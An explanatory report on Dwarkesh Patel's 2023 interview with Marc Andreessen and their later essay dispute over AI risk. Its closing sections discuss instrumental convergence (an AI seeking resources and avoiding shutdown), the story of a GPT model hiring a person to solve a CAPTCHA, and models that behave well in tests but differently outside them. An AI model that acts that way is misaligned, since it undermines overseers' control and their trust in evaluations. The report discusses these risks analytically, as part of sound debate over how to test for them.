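# Dwarkesh Patel's 2023 interview with Marc Andreessen on AI, technology and elites

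## What was the interview, and what did it say about AI?

On 1 February 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released a 79-minute interview with Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The show was then called The Lunar Society, but podcast directories now list the episode as Dwarkesh Podcast's *Marc Andreessen* (2023). The two men talked about startups, corporate managers, crypto, Twitter, universities and the future of the big technology companies. They spent a little over two minutes on artificial intelligence, and neither mentioned ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released two months earlier.

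Venture capital is money that investors put into young companies for a share of ownership. A firm like a16z raises it from outside backers called limited partners, many of them endowments and foundations. The firm usually holds the money for ten years or more and takes a cut of the profits when a startup succeeds. Each time the firm raises a new fund, the limited partners can decline to invest again.

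Andreessen had worked on both sides of that arrangement. Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* recounts that he co-created Mosaic, the web browser that became the foundation of Netscape, at the University of Illinois. Patel said that Netscape sold for $10 billion and Opsware, a later Andreessen company, for about $1.7 billion. Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded a16z in 2009. In *New Funds, New Era*, Horowitz (2024) recalled that it began with a $300 million fund and two general partners. By the time of the interview, it employed over 500 people and, by Patel's figure, managed about $35 billion.

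Patel said he was about ten in 2011, so he would have been in his early twenties when he recorded the episode. When Andreessen joked that mentioning pandemics would cost the show its Google ad revenue, Patel replied that he had too few views to earn any. On the transcript page, Patel told readers he was turning on paid subscriptions to help with the bills, and asked anyone who had to think twice about buying a coffee not to donate.

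Patel did not ask about AI risk in the interview, and Andreessen did not bring it up. They argued about it only in June 2023, in a pair of essays. Two terms from that dispute are misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend, and AI existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Large AI companies take both seriously. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*, for example, describes the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic and says that nobody should deploy such systems without being able to align and control them. The word "misalignment" occurs once in the interview transcript, when Andreessen is discussing crypto funds whose managers pay themselves every year on projects that might not pay off for many years.

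According to the published timestamps, the AI segment runs from 4:21 to 6:42, about 3% of the episode. Managerial capitalism, the theory that salaried managers have taken over the economy from owners, got almost ten minutes. Crypto got just under thirteen, more than any other subject. This split reflects Patel's questions, which were mostly about how venture capital works, rather than indifference to AI on Andreessen's part. In an earlier interview with McKinsey, Andreessen had named three promising fields for new companies, putting AI first, ahead of biotech and crypto.

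### The two minutes on AI

Andreessen was the first to bring up AI. Patel had observed that before Amazon's cloud service existed, the main bottleneck on new software was probably getting an application to users, and asked what the bottleneck was now. Andreessen answered, "overwhelmingly it's the impact AI is having on coding." An improvement in coding is hardly a bottleneck, so he seems to have heard a question about where the important change was.

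Andreessen then said that within five years AI might well transform "basically every application category". An ordinary application, as he described it, has a database, a front end for reaching it, and forms and menus that everyone has learned to use. He thought future applications might be much more of a dialogue, written or spoken, in which the person guides the machine, the machine does the work and reports back, and the person corrects it. Building such applications would need an entirely new set of tools, which barely existed in early 2023.

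Patel followed up by asking why AI was not one of a16z's focus areas, with a fund of its own. Andreessen replied that the firm creates separate funds for areas that are "structurally different in terms of how industries work." He described AI as "the next turn on software" and said it belonged in the core fund because software was the core of the firm.

AI came up only once more, about an hour in. Patel had asked what would happen to a16z if regulation or immaturity sank one of its sectors, with crypto as his example. Andreessen said that the firm had six investment areas and could afford to lose one or two, unless they turned out to be more closely linked than he would like. AI was his example of a link. It might turn out not to work, or get "outlawed", or make the economics worse, and then several sectors would suffer together. Every danger on that list is a danger to the firm's returns.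 (He had just complained that American regulators had in effect made new nuclear power illegal, so "outlawed" was not a throwaway word.)

### How the forecast has fared

The five years end in February 2028, fourteen months after this report's date of December 2026. Andreessen hedged nearly every sentence of the forecast with "might", so it can hardly be proved wrong. It makes more sense to ask how much of the change he described has happened, and to consider how people build software separately from what the finished applications look like.

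Andreessen's claims about building software have held up well. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to move Bun from the programming language Zig to another, Rust, in 11 days, as he describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Bun is a popular program for running, testing and packaging JavaScript code. Its 535,496 lines of Zig left much of the work of managing memory to the programmer, and Sumner was losing sleep over the resulting leaks and crashes. Rust rejects many of those errors before a program runs. Sumner had previously ruled out the move because he estimated that it would take a small team a full year, during which users would see no improvements.

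Sumner started by talking to Claude for about three hours about how each pattern in the old code should look in the new language, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the procedure on three files, then on all 1,448. At one point 64 copies of Claude were working in parallel. For each file, one copy wrote the translation and two others, which had not seen the first copy's reasoning, looked for errors. At its peak the system produced about 1,300 lines a minute. When the copies began to undo each other's work, Sumner rewrote their instructions, deliberately fixing the process and leaving the code to Claude. The final check was Bun's existing test suite, which had around a million assertions. The developer Simon Willison (2026) later found the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and concluded that the new version of Bun was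 running on millions of devices.

This example should be discounted somewhat because Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025, Sumner works there, and he had a model that wasn't yet public. Translating code also suits an AI system unusually well, because the old code specifies exactly what the new code must do and the tests show whether it does, while someone inventing a product has neither.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers messier work, the tasks its own researchers hand to coding agents. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share that agents finished without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at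 monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that top researchers were running up bills of $23,000 a day for agents, and that OpenAI still described humans as central to the work.

Both examples come from AI companies, which have the best models and little reason to economize on them, so they show the leading edge rather than the typical software department. Still, Andreessen said in early 2023 that the basic assumptions about how software gets built might completely change, and at the leading edge they have, more than a year before the end of the timeframe he gave.

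Neither the Bun rewrite nor OpenAI's measurements shows whether people now talk to programs that they used to click through, as Andreessen forecast. The rewrite deliberately kept Bun the same product, and OpenAI was measuring research work. Programming itself is the one category where something very like Andreessen's dialogue has arrived. Over eleven days, Sumner told the machine in plain English what he wanted, watched what came back, and corrected it in a loop, which fits the 2023 description almost line by line. But Andreessen said *every* category, and programmers were always likely to be the first to get AI tools that suited them.

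a16z's own investments give only a weak hint. The firm raised $1 billion for a fund called Apps in 2024 and $1.7 billion for its successor in 2026. It evidently expects applications to remain a business, but the sums don't reveal how many of those applications are conversations.

Later in the interview, Andreessen gave a reason to doubt the five-year deadline. Asked about the future of big technology companies, he said that education, healthcare, real estate, finance, law and government were only starting to open up to startups, and that these were complicated markets and hard to work in. Those sectors use an enormous number of applications. He also said that the consequences of the printing press took 200 years to play out. By April 2026 this slower view prevailed, at least in the summary of Andreessen Horowitz's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), which says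 that the messy reality of eight billion people means both AI's utopians and its doomers expect change to come too fast. That is hard to reconcile with AI upending every kind of application by February 2028. On present evidence, the claim looks right for programming and unproven for most other kinds of application.

### Did a16z need an AI fund after all?

For three years the firm stuck to what Andreessen had told Patel. In April 2024 it raised $7.2 billion for American Dynamism (its name for defense and other national-interest companies), Apps, Games, Infrastructure and Growth, none of which had AI in its name. Horowitz explained the divisions much as Andreessen had, by the different expertise each field demands. But he also wrote that founders of AI model companies need entirely different networks and capabilities from founders of biotech companies, which could easily have been used to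 argue for an AI fund.

A year later the firm seemed about to do so. Reuters' *Andreessen Horowitz seeks to raise $20 billion megafund* (2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that a16z had told its limited partners about a fund of roughly $20 billion dedicated to growth-stage AI companies. In January 2026 it instead announced funds worth just over $15 billion, again with conventional names; the largest, for growth, held $6.75 billion. By then the labels had started to lose their meaning. Horowitz (2026), in *Why Are We Here?*, called AI and crypto the key architectures of the future, while Reuters' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion across five funds for tech startup investments* (2026) described the $1.7 billion Infrastructure fund as an AI infrastructure fund.

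In August 2026, Andreessen Horowitz's *The Machine Age Fund* announced a $1.1 billion fund for the "physical buildout of AI": chips, memory, networking, data centers, robots, and AI appliances for the home. The firm's reasons are mostly physical. A rack of servers that once drew 5 to 10 kilowatts now draws 100 to 250, and the firm expects that to reach a megawatt within three years. Hardware startups, once a small part of the proposals it receives, now make up more than 20%.

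a16z's new fund doesn't contradict what Andreessen said in 2023, because his rule was that separate funds are for industries that work differently, and making chips and cooling systems is very different from writing software. If he made a mistake, it was to describe AI as *only* the next stage of software, when it would also need electricity and buildings on a scale that software investors had never had to think about. The Next Web's *a16z has raised $1.1bn to invest in the physical layer of AI* (2026) describes the fund as a bet that electrical transformers, substations and thermal design are what's scarce, which is a better answer to Patel's question about bottlenecks than the one he got in the interview.

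### The argument about NFTs

Patel did not challenge the AI forecast. He pushed much harder on crypto, especially NFTs (non-fungible tokens), which are tradable digital records of ownership, often of an image. a16z had invested heavily in crypto, and Patel wanted to know how it told a useful new service from speculation.

Andreessen began by defining speculation narrowly, as daily trading on price movements. He said a16z did none of that; it bought stakes in crypto ventures and held them for at least five or ten years, as it would with any startup. Patel tried again with baseball cards, which people buy because the price may rise although nobody has produced anything. "Baseball cards are a totally valid good and service," said Andreessen. Patel asked whether they would raise median incomes even slightly. Andreessen replied that some people make their living from them, and that art has always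 been part of the economy. He said collectors who gamble on unknown painters also support those painters, one of whom may be the next Picasso. He attributed the general distaste for such trading to an ancient taboo against money.

Patel then said that the stock and bond markets are useful because their prices help determine where capital goes, for instance whether a company builds its factory in Milwaukee or Toronto. He asked what the price of an NFT helps determine, and why it would matter if that price were accurate.

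Andreessen said many future NFTs would represent claims on real property, but he chose to defend the kind that people mock, on the grounds that they are art. A perfect copy of the Mona Lisa would cost about $25 in canvas and paint, he said, while the original might fetch $10 billion because people care about it. When Patel asked whether flying cars and SpaceX belonged in a different category, Andreessen conceded that if he could fund only Edison or Beethoven, he should probably pick Edison. But he said nobody has to choose, because "there's only one Elon" and the world has far more capital than good projects.

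Andreessen's Mona Lisa argument explains why someone would pay for an image, but it doesn't answer Patel's question about what the trading accomplishes once the image exists. He also didn't answer the question about median incomes, because the example of a few people earning a living from baseball cards doesn't show what the median person earns. His example of unknown painters comes closest to an answer, since money does reach artists if resale prices encourage collectors to buy new work. But he offered no evidence that NFTs had this effect on any scale.

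His point about plentiful capital is stronger, and it weakens the complaint that a dollar spent on NFTs is a dollar taken from flying cars. But a few minutes earlier, discussing whether a16z should manage $100 billion, Andreessen had said that the real limit was the number of great entrepreneurs. If so, one could still object that an NFT company occupies a founder and engineers who might have built something else, and by his own account such people are scarce. Patel did not follow this up, and moved on to the future of venture capital.

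The firm was still raising money for crypto in May 2026, when it closed a fifth crypto fund, of $2.2 billion, according to *a16z Raises $1.1 Billion For The Machine Age Fund* (2026), by its lawyers at Cooley. That is twice the size of its AI hardware fund, but the crypto fund covers crypto in general, so its size doesn't show how NFTs have fared.

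## Why did Andreessen think managers and regulators block new technology?

Andreessen told Patel that new things have to come from startups, because the people who run large organizations don't build them. He took this framework from *The Managerial Revolution* (1941), by the American philosopher James Burnham. Patel had brought up Burnham when he asked whether venture capitalists belonged to the managerial elite.

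In Andreessen's telling, capitalism used to be "bourgeois capitalism", in which one person owned and ran a business and often put their name on it, as Henry Ford did. During the twentieth century, companies became too large, complex and technical for one owner to run. Ownership spread to perhaps a million shareholders who pay the company no attention, and control passed to professional managers, who might own 1% of it. This was managerial capitalism, and Andreessen agreed with Burnham that it was inevitable. He also granted that managers are often very good at running things at scale.

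Andreessen said managers "can't and won't build new things" because they lack the training, the temperament and the incentive. A manager on annual pay, he said, wants to keep the job for as long as possible and avoid anything risky. He looked to tech founders to build new things instead, and saw them as throwbacks to Ford and Edison. He estimated that about 99% of the economy is managerial and said venture capital helps sustain the other 1%. He predicted that "there will be no innovation forever" if venture capital failed or a government outlawed it.

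Andreessen expected most of a16z's own companies to become managerial too. They then stop building and their most ambitious people leave, some of whom return to a16z for money to start again. Managerialism therefore hurts invention but brings business to venture capitalists. Andreessen more or less acknowledged this when he said that firms like his might have no reason to exist if great companies kept operating as their founders had for a century.

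### What Burnham argued

Burnham argues in his book that scale and complexity give power to managers, and he declines several times to say whether this is good or bad. Most of the rest of Andreessen's argument is his own, and he and Burnham disagree outright about invention.

Burnham and Andreessen mean different people by "managers". Burnham described four groups in an imaginary car company. Production managers and plant superintendents organize the making of the cars, and he called only these people "managers". Executives, who include most of the best-paid officials, set prices and arrange loans so that the company makes a profit. Finance-capitalists, such as bankers and the directors they appoint, have interests across many companies and may care little about any one of them. Stockholders mostly wait for dividends. Andreessen's cautious chief executive would usually be one of Burnham's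 executives.

The bigger difference is that Burnham thought managers would rule by controlling governments, which would own the major factories, mines and railroads. Capitalists would disappear as a class within "a couple of decades at most". This did not happen in the United States, so when Andreessen told Patel that the transition was basically complete, he was describing a much milder change than the one Burnham predicted. His picture of scattered shareholders and managers who own almost nothing is closer to *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, by Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means. Burnham discussed that book at length and thought its central idea, the separation of ownership from control, made no sense, because whoever controls a thing is its real owner.

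Burnham's view of new technology was nearly the opposite of Andreessen's. He complained that capitalism left hundreds of inventions unused because using them would wreck the existing order. He thought a managerial economy would be better at adopting inventions because it wouldn't have to protect profits from disruption, and he cited Nazi Germany's synthetic substitutes for scarce raw materials. He came closest to Andreessen's view when he predicted that managerial societies would have crises of their own, some of them caused by abrupt changes in technology that a bureaucracy had to deal with.

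Andreessen may still be right about managers, but he needs to support the claim with evidence rather than Burnham's authority. Burnham had a poor record as a forecaster anyway.

Patel's use of the book was also shaky. He quoted Burnham as calling the finance capitalist's rise "the decisive phase in the managerial revolution." In the chapter that defines the managers, Burnham uses "decisive phase" for the point at which production can do without finance-capitalists and stockholders. Patel may have had another passage in mind, where the great capitalist families leave the running of factories to others and retreat to finance, then retreat again to their yachts. A 1941 article, also titled *The Managerial Revolution*, summarizes this as a withdrawal "from production to finance to economic idleness". In that account, finance is a stage in the capitalists' withdrawal. Andreessen did not challenge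 the quotation.

### Are venture capitalists managers too?

Patel pointed out that a16z gets board seats and preferred shares, which typically entitle their holders to be paid ahead of ordinary shareholders. He asked whether Burnham would see people who have some control without being the owners. Andreessen conceded most of the point. He said Burnham would call a16z a "hybrid", a managerial entity whose business is to create bourgeois companies, and would give the firm credit for it.

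The credit seems doubtful, because a firm with stakes in many companies and seats on their boards looks most like Burnham's finance-capitalists, who in his view took by far the largest rewards for work that production didn't need. But Burnham was thinking of people who merge companies and sell securities, and a16z often pays for a company's first product. Andreessen and Burnham agree that capital is plentiful, though Burnham saw idle investment funds as a symptom of capitalism's last years.

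Patel then asked whether a16z would itself turn managerial over the next five decades. Andreessen replied that he and Horowitz controlled the firm, with no board or outside shareholders, and that while they ran it, it would be as bourgeois as an investment firm can be. After that, he said, the firm would face the succession problem. Founders can choose a successor as difficult and inventive as themselves or one who can run a large organization, and they almost always choose the second. The successor is often a long-suffering deputy who has spent ten or fifteen years keeping everybody from quitting. Many founders later wish they had picked a younger person from deeper in the company. Andreessen didn't say that a16z would escape this problem, and nothing in his theory suggests that it would.

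Patel could have pressed harder here. The money a16z invests belongs mostly to its limited partners, who have no say in running the firm. Two people control billions of dollars of other people's capital, which is a fair example of the separation of ownership from control that Andreessen had just described as the mark of managerial capitalism.

### Do managers really invent less?

The 99% figure is hard to test because Andreessen never said what he was counting. Among public companies, where professional managers ought to be most common, *Are Founder CEOs Effective Innovators?* puts founders' share of chief executive positions at 12–13%, and Fitzgerald (2022), in *Til Death Do Us Part*, puts it at over 10%. The 1% that Andreessen's figure leaves for founders is much too low as a count of companies, though he probably never meant it as a measurement.

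Economists can more easily study whether managers invent less, and they have mostly used patents to do it. They count how often later patents cite a given patent, assuming that important inventions get cited more.

Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, studied companies first selling shares to the public, which is roughly when Andreessen's scattered shareholders arrive. He compared companies that went public with companies that filed to do so and then withdrew. Comparing companies before and after they went public would have been misleading, because companies tend to go public just after a breakthrough, and their next few years look less innovative by comparison. The companies that withdrew might also differ from the rest, so Bernstein made use of chance movements in the stock market. A company was much more likely to withdraw if the NASDAQ fell in the two months after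 it filed, for reasons that had little to do with its research.

Going public cut the novelty of a company's inventions by about 40% over the next five years, as measured by citations, while the number of patents stayed the same. The study covered nearly 2,000 companies between 1985 and 2003. Andrews (2013), summarizing it for Stanford's business school, reported that inventors became about 18% more likely to leave and that the quality of patents by those who stayed fell by 48%. Bernstein also found that newly public companies were more likely to generate spin-offs, and that patents acquired by buying other firms grew to almost a third of their portfolios. This closely resembles the cycle Andreessen described, in which inventive people leave and the big company buys inventions back.

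The likely cause of the fall in innovation fits Andreessen's account less well, since he thinks managers go wrong because owners aren't watching. Andrews reports that innovation fell much further at companies where someone other than the chief executive chaired the board, which usually leaves the chief executive more exposed to investors. If that exposure explains the difference, part of the problem is that owners watch the share price too closely, and managers with more freedom from them would do better. Bernstein also considers a more innocent explanation, that companies with new access to capital turn to selling what they have already invented.

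Going public isn't the same as losing a founder, though, since many founders stay on. In *Founder CEOs and innovation*, Lee, Kim and Bae (2020) directly tested what happens when a founder is replaced. Boards often replace founders when a company is in trouble, which would make the successors look bad, so the researchers studied American public companies whose chief executives died suddenly between 1979 and 2002. Replacing a founder with a professional chief executive was associated with a 43.8% fall in patents weighted by citations, even after allowing for research spending. Founders didn't spend more on research than professionals, but their companies produced more of both the best and the worst patents, which suggests a greater appetite for risk. Inventors also tended to leave once the founder was gone.

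This is probably the best evidence for Andreessen's view. It should be discounted somewhat, because a founder's sudden death disrupts a company in ways that a planned handover might not. It also shows only that managers invent a good deal less than founders, while Andreessen had said that they can't invent at all.

Professional managers also differ a lot from one another. Custódio, Ferreira and Matos (2017), in *Do General Managerial Skills Spur Innovation?*, scored the chief executives of 1,500 large American companies from 1993 to 2003 on how many positions, firms and industries they had worked in, whether they had been chief executive elsewhere, and whether they had worked for a conglomerate. A high scorer closely fits the description of a professional manager. Yet companies under high scorers produced more patents, by 7% to 19% for each standard deviation in the score, and those patents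 more often involved exploring new technology. The paper's preferred explanation is that failure does less harm to a generalist's career. After being forced out, generalists took 8 months on average to find a new position, compared with 20 for specialists.

That supports Andreessen's point about incentives, because the people who avoid risk are those with a job to protect. But it undermines his conclusion that managers as a class can't do anything new. Custódio and colleagues acknowledge, however, that they can't fully rule out inventive companies choosing generalists in the first place. Cummings and Knott, in *Outside CEOs and innovation*, found that companies' research became less productive under chief executives hired from outside, and they suspect that outsiders lack the technical knowledge to manage it. If they are right, an engineer promoted from within might manage research well without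 owning any of the company.

All of these studies compare companies with one another. For the economy as a whole, Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2019), in *How Destructive is Innovation?*, used changes in employment to infer that most productivity growth comes from existing firms. A company that loses its market to a rival's better product should shed many workers, while a company that improves its own product should change size only a little, and small changes are much more common. According to NBER's *Does Creative Destruction Really Drive Economic Growth?* (2017), established companies improving their own products accounted for an estimated 77% of growth between 2003 and 2013, and displacing competitors' products for 19%. The figures for 1976–86 were 65% and 27%.

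Andreessen could fairly reply that managers are supposed to improve existing products, and that he was talking about new things. He could add, also fairly, that Garcia-Macia and colleagues count any firm at least five years old as established, which would group a founder-run Amazon with the firms run by managers. Still, if most growth comes from steady improvement, an economy without venture capital would be poorer and duller but would still advance.

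Andreessen himself supplied a further objection to "no innovation forever". About ten minutes later he recommended a book by the venture capitalist Bill Janeway, who argues that venture capital has only really worked in computing and biotech, because the federal government had already paid for decades of basic research there. Andreessen was somewhat more hopeful about other fields, but he thought there was a lot to the argument, and he called a shortage of such research the scariest way for a16z to fail. Government agencies and universities are among the most managerial institutions, so if Janeway is right, the 1% has depended on discoveries that the 99% paid for.

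### The leading AI companies

The theory has a mixed record in AI. Of the three leading developers in late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI are young companies, as Andreessen would have predicted. Google is a large incumbent run by a professional chief executive, so by his reasoning it shouldn't be among them. It was also run by one in 2017, when its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

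Later events fit Andreessen's argument better. All eight of the transformer's inventors eventually left Google, several of them to found startups, and OpenAI turned the idea into a chatbot with a mass audience. Google's founders also hold special voting shares, so managers never took complete control there. But if a company can hire a professional chief executive, keep its founders' votes and remain at the front of a new technology for a decade, the line between bourgeois and managerial firms is much less clear than a 99-to-1 split suggests. Frontier AI also needs a great deal of money, hardware and coordination, and Andreessen said managers are good at running things at scale.

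### Nuclear power and fusion

Andreessen saw other obstacles besides managers. He told Patel that innovation "could just be outlawed", and he thought this had already happened to nuclear power. Burnham would have counted the regulators responsible as managers, since he included commissioners and bureau heads in that group.

Andreessen's evidence was a false claim that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission "has not authorized a new nuclear design since its inception" nearly fifty years earlier. The Commission, which opened in 1975, certified General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor in 1997 and Westinghouse's AP1000 in 2006, among others. It certified a small reactor from NuScale in January 2023, the month before the interview came out, and approved a more powerful version in May 2025. Building new reactors was not "just illegal" either. The Commission had licensed two AP1000s at the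 Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012, and the first began commercial operation in July 2023.

A weaker claim, that slow and demanding regulation makes reactors expensive and late, may still be right. Those two reactors are the only ones of any certified design that American utilities have brought into service, a poor record for half a century. Two more AP1000s, in South Carolina, had their licenses, but their owners abandoned them in 2017 because of the cost. Reformers would need different remedies for expense and delay than for a ban.

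Andreessen was even more definite about fusion. He admired the founders and their products but said he saw no prospect of fusion being legal in the United States: "I just think it's impossible and can't be done." In April 2023, less than three months after the interview appeared, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided to regulate fusion machines under the rules it uses for radioactive materials and particle accelerators, which are much lighter than those for conventional reactors. The decision didn't show that a fusion plant would work, but it provided the legal route that Andreessen had called impossible.

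### Is half the economy a lost cause?

Patel's broadest challenge concerned education and healthcare. He said that even if a startup built a better school system, the government would still spend trillions of dollars on the old one. He asked whether we should accept that about half of GDP will be wasted and try to make the other half really good.

Andreessen answered mainly by attacking universities, which he called "a literal cartel". Part of his attack describes a real mechanism. American students can use federal loans only at colleges accredited by an approved body, and he said that current university administrators staff those bodies, so existing universities decide who may compete with them. He explained how rules protect existing institutions more specifically here than in anything he said about nuclear power.

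Other parts of Andreessen's argument were careless. He said that Stanford has more administrators than students. Stanford has roughly 17,000 students, so the claim could be close to true only if "administrators" included nearly all employees who don't teach, even lab technicians and groundskeepers. He also said that most university research is fake because it fails to replicate. But a result can fail to replicate without being faked, and he had earlier traced venture capital's success in computing to work done in engineering schools.

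Andreessen was as gloomy about healthcare as he was about education, saying that huge spending barely changes how long people live. He expected technology to help in both fields, but he couldn't say whether the revolution in education would come now or in ten years, or whether startups or fed-up employers would lead it. Patel had asked what would happen in the meantime to the trillions that governments spend on the old systems, but Andreessen never answered.

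## What did the two men disagree about when the subject became AI risk?

Andreessen and Patel disagreed mainly about whether people could lose control of AI systems as capable as themselves. They had skipped AI risk in the interview, but four months later, on 6 June 2023, a16z published Andreessen's essay of nearly 7,000 words on the subject. Patel replied the same month with "Contra Marc Andreessen on AI", though the two agreed on more than that title suggests.

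Andreessen wrote his essay with politicians in mind because, he said, a "hysterical freakout" over AI had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*).

### Andreessen's case

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) started by claiming that intelligence improves almost everything in human life, and that AI could give people much more of it. Every child would have an infinitely patient tutor, and every scientist, doctor and head of government would have a similar assistant. He expected faster growth, higher wages and new medicines. He even expected fewer deaths in war, because commanders with AI advisers would make fewer terrible decisions. He called developing AI a "moral obligation".

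Andreessen discussed five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He accepted only the last. On jobs, he argued that machines make goods cheaper, so people have money left for other things, and the industries that supply those things hire the displaced workers. On inequality, he argued that whoever owns a technology gets richest by selling it to everybody. He thought existing laws covered the likely uses of AI by criminals and terrorists, and that governments should use AI to defend against them.

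Andreessen called the fear of extinction a "category error", meaning that it gives AI a property nothing of its kind can have. He argued that animals fight to survive because billions of years of evolution prepared them to, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. "AI doesn't want, it doesn't have goals," he wrote, because it isn't alive and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He also asked what evidence would prove the fear wrong, and complained that its believers mostly had no answer.

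Andreessen thought those believers were half of a coalition of "Baptists" and "bootleggers", a term economists use for some reform movements. It comes from America's ban on alcohol in the 1920s, which pleased Baptists who sincerely thought drink was ruining society and enriched bootleggers who sold it illegally. In AI, his Baptists were the people who honestly feared catastrophe, and his bootleggers were chief executives who wanted rules that would keep out startups and free, open-source models. He thought bootleggers usually win. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", he wrote, and those banks are now much larger. He had made the same argument to Patel about universities and college accreditation.

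Andreessen said that people who study AI risk for a living were paid to be "doomers", and that their movement had become an apocalypse cult.

Andreessen wanted companies of every size to build AI as fast as they could, with no regulatory barriers to open source. He thought the greatest risk was that China would get ahead.

### How much Patel accepted

Patel agreed that people overstate the risks from misinformation and inequality. He thought that naive regulation would probably do more harm than good, that a Chinese lead in AI would be bad, and that technology had greatly improved life. But he complained that Andreessen "substitutes aphorisms for arguments" and dismisses the possibility that people will fail to control AI systems at or above human level.

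One of Patel's readers protested that Andreessen had promised only to augment human intelligence, not to surpass it. But Andreessen also wrote that AI would probably become "the control layer for everything in the world", and he was willing to imagine machines doing all existing human work. If he expects AI to do that much, comparing it to a toaster doesn't settle whether people can control it. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, noticed the same inconsistency. He pointed out that Andreessen describes AI as infinitely compassionate when praising it but as just code when defending it. Jacobs saw no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he thought Andreessen had failed to answer people who did.

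The two men also used the word "alignment" differently. Andreessen took it to mean the effort to stop AI from producing hate speech and misinformation, and he compared it to the fights over censorship on social media. Patel meant getting a system to do what its developers intend. Someone can oppose speech codes and want alignment in Patel's sense without contradiction, so Andreessen's attack on the "thought police" mostly didn't apply to Patel's position.

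### Does "not alive" mean "no goals"?

Andreessen's sentence about goals drew the most scorn. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from another venture capital firm, Point Nine, said that if there were a prize for squeezing the most "questionable assumptions and illogical conclusions into a short sentence", this one might win.

The scorn is mostly fair, though Andreessen may well be right that AI has no goals if a goal is a felt desire. A guided missile has no desires either, yet it turns when its target turns. Anyone trying to stop a system needs to know whether it will keep working toward a result and find another route when the first is blocked, which it can do without being alive.

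His point about evolution is better. AI didn't evolve to fear death, so there is no reason to assume that it shares an animal's urge to survive. People who worry about AI usually answer that a capable system might seek resources and try to avoid being switched off even without that urge, because both would help it reach almost any goal. They call this instrumental convergence. In a comment on *The Dial of Progress* (2023), an essay by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, one skeptic replied that AI systems had no incentive to learn such intermediate goals, except in reinforcement learning with very few constraints, which the skeptic considered useless in practice. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. The skeptic had a reasonable case in 2023, but AI companies have since come to rely on reinforcement learning.

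Patel's own examples concern Andreessen's other claim, that people control AI. Patel wrote that the scientists who built the Chernobyl nuclear plant didn't want a meltdown, and that the biologists at the Wuhan Institute of Virology didn't want to release a pandemic. Wuhan was a poor choice, because nobody has established that the pandemic began in the laboratory, and a reader objected to it. But Chernobyl is enough to make the point, because a reactor has no goals and its operators still lost control of it. Even if Andreessen were right about goals, he would need a further argument to show that AI is safe.

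### Should law wait for a demonstrated harm?

The best objection to Patel came from a reader who thought law should rest on firm evidence. The reader wrote that nuclear bombs exist and that anyone can show that viruses spread and make people ill, but that a machine that escapes human control was still imaginary. The reader compared regulating AI on that basis to regulating lasers in case somebody built one that could burn through the Earth's core.

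This is a strong argument against many particular laws, and Patel had already conceded that most of them would probably backfire. It's weaker as a general rule, because some harms can't be demonstrated in advance without causing them. A commenter on Mowshowitz's *AI #16* (2023) gave the example of the first atomic bomb test, before which physicists considered whether the explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere. An experiment could have confirmed that fear only by killing everyone, so they did calculations first and correctly concluded that it wouldn't happen. The commenter added that AI has no theory good enough for such a calculation. This is a problem for both sides, because without a theory nobody can calculate that AI will be safe or that it will be dangerous.

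Andreessen asked what anyone could test about AI risk. He had some reason to complain about the answers, but by June 2023 people were at least trying to provide them.

### Early attempts at a test

In one widely repeated story, a GPT model under test hired a person through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out. A critic who went through the details concluded that the story was bogus. Mowshowitz disagreed, writing that the testers wanted to know whether a model would behave this way once it had its full capabilities, and that the obstacles in the test would no longer prevent it.

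Even if the critic was right about this case, it suggests the kind of test Andreessen had asked for. Researchers can check whether a model looks for ways around obstacles, such as hiring a human. If capable models never did so, even with many chances, that would be evidence against the worry.

Andreessen had also asked how anyone would know that AI was entering a danger zone. Anthropic had a proposal for this, which Mowshowitz reviewed in the same post. Developers would have to evaluate their models, and any developer whose model failed to meet the standard would stop and notify regulators. Mowshowitz mostly approved, but he noticed that a developer over the risk threshold would only have to choose "appropriate safeguards", not bring the risk back below the threshold. He also distrusted the request for lightweight audits that wouldn't hurt competitiveness. Andreessen would probably have called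 the proposal bootlegging, since it came from an AI company asking for rules, but it was an answer to his question.

Andreessen's remedy for misuse has a gap here too. Laws against hacking deter and punish people who mean to hack, but there might be no such person if an AI system broke into a computer while doing some other task.

Tests like these can't settle whether AI could cause human extinction. To do so, an AI system would have to defeat every attempt to stop it, which is far harder than getting past a CAPTCHA. Good results wouldn't settle the question either, because a model that behaves well in a test might behave differently outside it.

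But they do undermine the charge of a category error. Finding out whether a model pursues something its developers didn't intend takes experiments, and the fact that the model isn't alive can't settle the question alone.

### Do the worriers' motives matter?

Andreessen admitted in the essay that identifying the bootleggers and attacking their motives wasn't enough, and that the Baptists might be right. But he spent much of his section on extinction discussing motives. One of Patel's readers pointed out that even if everyone worried about AI belonged to a cult, that wouldn't settle whether AI will kill anyone.

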